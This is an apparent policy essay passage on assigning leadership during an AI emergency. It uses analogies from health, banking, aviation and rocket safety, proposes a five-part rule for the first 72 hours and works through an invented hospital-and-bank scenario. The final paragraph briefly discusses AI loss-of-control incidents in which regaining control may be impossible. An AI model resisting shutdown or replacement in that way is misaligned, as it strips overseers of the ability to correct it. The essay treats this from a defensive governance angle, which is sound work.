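The simplest way to settle the lead early is to name a default, a body that takes charge while the cause is unknown and keeps the job until someone names another. The Cabinet Office has this role in Britain. But naming an office does not put a particular person in charge. An internal review of the government's crisis work, quoted in Newcastle Herald's *COVID-19 review urges shake-up of UK response to crises*, found that it "invariably takes too long" for an official to become established as the lead, and that how much authority the official has often remains unclear. The review recommended a permanent crisis team in the Cabinet Office, according to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*. The review predates the 2025 edition of the Amber Book, which may have fixed some of the problem.

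A trigger sends a problem to the centre of government once the problem meets a stated condition, whether or not the departments want help. Under international health rules, for example, a country with an unusual outbreak answers four questions: is the impact serious, is the event unexpected, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. None of the questions is about the cause. However, the government answering them may have reasons to say no, such as fear of a travel ban.

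*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. That threshold may suit long-term planning, but it would trigger a response too late, because the hypothetical emergency might have harmed only a few patients by hour 6.

A tie-breaker is a named person who must settle a disagreement within a set time. Britain has a named decision-maker for shipping emergencies. After the tanker Sea Empress spilled about 72,000 tonnes of oil off Wales in 1996, the government created a post for one official who can direct shipowners, salvors and harbours when a damaged ship threatens the coast. Ministers can replace this official but by convention do not interfere during an incident.

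The eurozone's rules for failing banks include a time limit. When the Single Resolution Board decides how to deal with a bank, the European Commission and national governments have 24 hours to object. In June 2017 the Commission approved the sale of Spain's Banco Popular on the same morning as the Board's decision. But the limit applies only to banks that qualify. Later that month the Board decided that two banks in the Venice region did not, and left them to Italy. Officials could similarly argue about whether a faulty model was an AI emergency.

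Hand-over conditions specify what evidence shifts the lead, and to which agency. When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds reasonable signs of a deliberate crime, the FBI takes priority. Congress added this rule in 2000, after the two agencies had clashed over TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The FBI looked for a crime for 16 months, and the board concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had probably ignited. The condition is easy to meet, so a mistaken suspicion could still shift the lead. But the FBI would take over only the investigation, which limits the damage.

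Powers delegated in advance let a named official act without further permission. At American rocket launches, a safety officer can destroy a rocket that leaves its planned path. In 1986 the officer on duty destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's two boosters, which had kept flying after the shuttle broke apart. This works because engineers can define a safe flight path before launch, which is much harder for an AI model's behaviour. The officer also needs equipment that works. In April 2023 the destruct charges on SpaceX's Starship fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds.

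In the UK, the lead department drafts and implements emergency regulations while the Cabinet Office coordinates, according to the UK Government. If the Prime Minister has not yet chosen a lead department, it is unclear who would start drafting. Lawyers could reduce any delay by preparing a draft for AI emergencies now.

### Proposals for AI emergencies

Most AI proposals concern the ability to detect and stop a dangerous system, and leave open who would be in charge. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, suggested that the US government prepare plans for different AI threats. It also covered what officials would need to halt a system quickly, such as the locations of major data centres and a way to shut one down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn within hours, though no such plan was public. There was little agreement on who may use that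 power, or when.

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights, designing systems to be secure from the start and strengthening safety culture. These steps should make emergencies rarer, but they wouldn't determine who leads the response to one.

In Britain, Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, expect that powerful models could spread widely within a few years. They want the government to prepare responses as well as try to prevent harm, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post that supports their position. The post also raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, which any trigger has to specify. The Centre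 has also called for a British system for reporting AI incidents, which would give that person information on which to base the decision.

The US Super Intelligence Force has the broadest official task. According to Townhall, it will review how agencies learn of AI failures and recommend how the government could respond better, including with the powers it already has. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, citing POLITICO, describes a charter that covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. The Force's members include officials from the NSA and the health department. It lasts for 120 days, but the White House chief of staff can extend it or hand its work to another agency. The reported charter sets no conditions for either decision.

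In November the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The Force's vice chair, Emil Michael, also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The administration has not announced any mandatory reporting. If the final scheme asks infrastructure companies only about attacks, a hospital would again not be asked to report a faulty model when no attack was involved.

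### A rule for the first three days

A government could combine the five devices as follows. The time limits are judgements, and an exercise might show that they are too short.

1. **Default lead.** If one sector is affected, its ministry leads. If several are, a duty officer in the central crisis staff leads until the head of government names someone else. Each ministry still looks after its own sector.
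2. **Trigger.** An operator, regulator or supplier must phone the duty officer within an hour if three of these four statements are true: somebody is seriously hurt or an essential service has failed; an AI model is involved; staff cannot explain the failure; another organisation has the same trouble.
3. **Tie-breaker.** If public bodies disagree about what the supplier should do, a named minister or White House official has one hour to decide. If that person does not, a named deputy must decide within the next hour.
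4. **Hand-over.** The police or a security agency takes over the search for a culprit when there is reasonable evidence of a deliberate act. It takes over the whole response only if the evidence is good and the next step is urgent and one that only it can take. The hand-over is in writing and ends 72 hours after the emergency began unless the head of government renews it.
5. **Delegated power.** For the first 72 hours of the emergency, the tie-breaker can order the supplier to keep a copy of the running system, restore an earlier version or disconnect some customers. These orders lapse at the end of that time unless the head of government renews them. The supplier can challenge an order in court but has to comply in the meantime.

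Only a legislature could require private companies to phone or give the government power over the supplier. Until then, the government could only ask them to cooperate.

| Hour | What the rule does in the invented emergency | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hospital with wrong doses and a bank with blocked payments each meet three conditions and phone the same officer, without knowing about each other. | Sector ministries, then the duty officer once the calls come in |
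| 6 | The health ministry wants the old version now, the bank supervisor wants to wait, and the cyber agency wants a copy. By hour 8 the tie-breaker has ordered a copy, then the old version for hospitals, and for banks after they close. | The duty officer |
| 24 | Traces of an intruder justify giving the search to the police or a security agency. They do not justify moving the rest, because nobody has tied the intruder to the update. | The duty officer, with a separate lead for the investigation |
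| 72 | The order and the hand-over expire unless someone renews them. Ministers name a lead for recovery. | The health and finance ministries, or whomever the head of government names |

### Where the rule would still fail

The first phone call is the step most likely to fail, because the people who should make it may not know that AI is involved. A nurse who thinks a colleague typed the wrong dose has no reason to suspect an AI model, and a bank may not know that its screening tool contains one. A low threshold for calling the duty officer partly makes up for this. Even 200 false alarms a year, at half an hour each, would take only 100 hours of the officer's time. The threshold for waking the Prime Minister should be much higher.

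The tie-breaker can decide quickly and still be wrong. If the old version turns out to have the same fault, the tie-breaker would have to choose between dangerous prescriptions and late wages by a deadline, without all the facts about either. Independent bank supervisors could also keep using their own powers over banks, so the tie-breaker would settle only what the government tells the supplier.

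The delegated power could be abused, as critics of the June order would point out. The 72-hour limit and the right to go to court reduce that risk but don't remove it, because a company that depends on government contracts may prefer not to sue. A president could also ignore the rule and change the lead partway through an emergency, as the White House did in March 2020 when it put FEMA in charge of Covid-19 operations.

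Rules that work well within each country could still lead to conflicting orders. A Belgian tie-breaker and a Dutch one could each decide within an hour and give the same supplier opposite orders. A treaty could name one of them in advance, perhaps the one in the supplier's home country, but other governments would then have to trust a foreign official with decisions that affect their own patients.

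The rule also works only if somebody can still switch the model off or replace it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI system would mean very heavy losses from those in which it is impossible. In the first case, a clear lead could decide quickly which losses to accept. In the second, an order to the supplier would have no effect. Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand in limiting what such a system could attack, and most of that work would fall to the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids.
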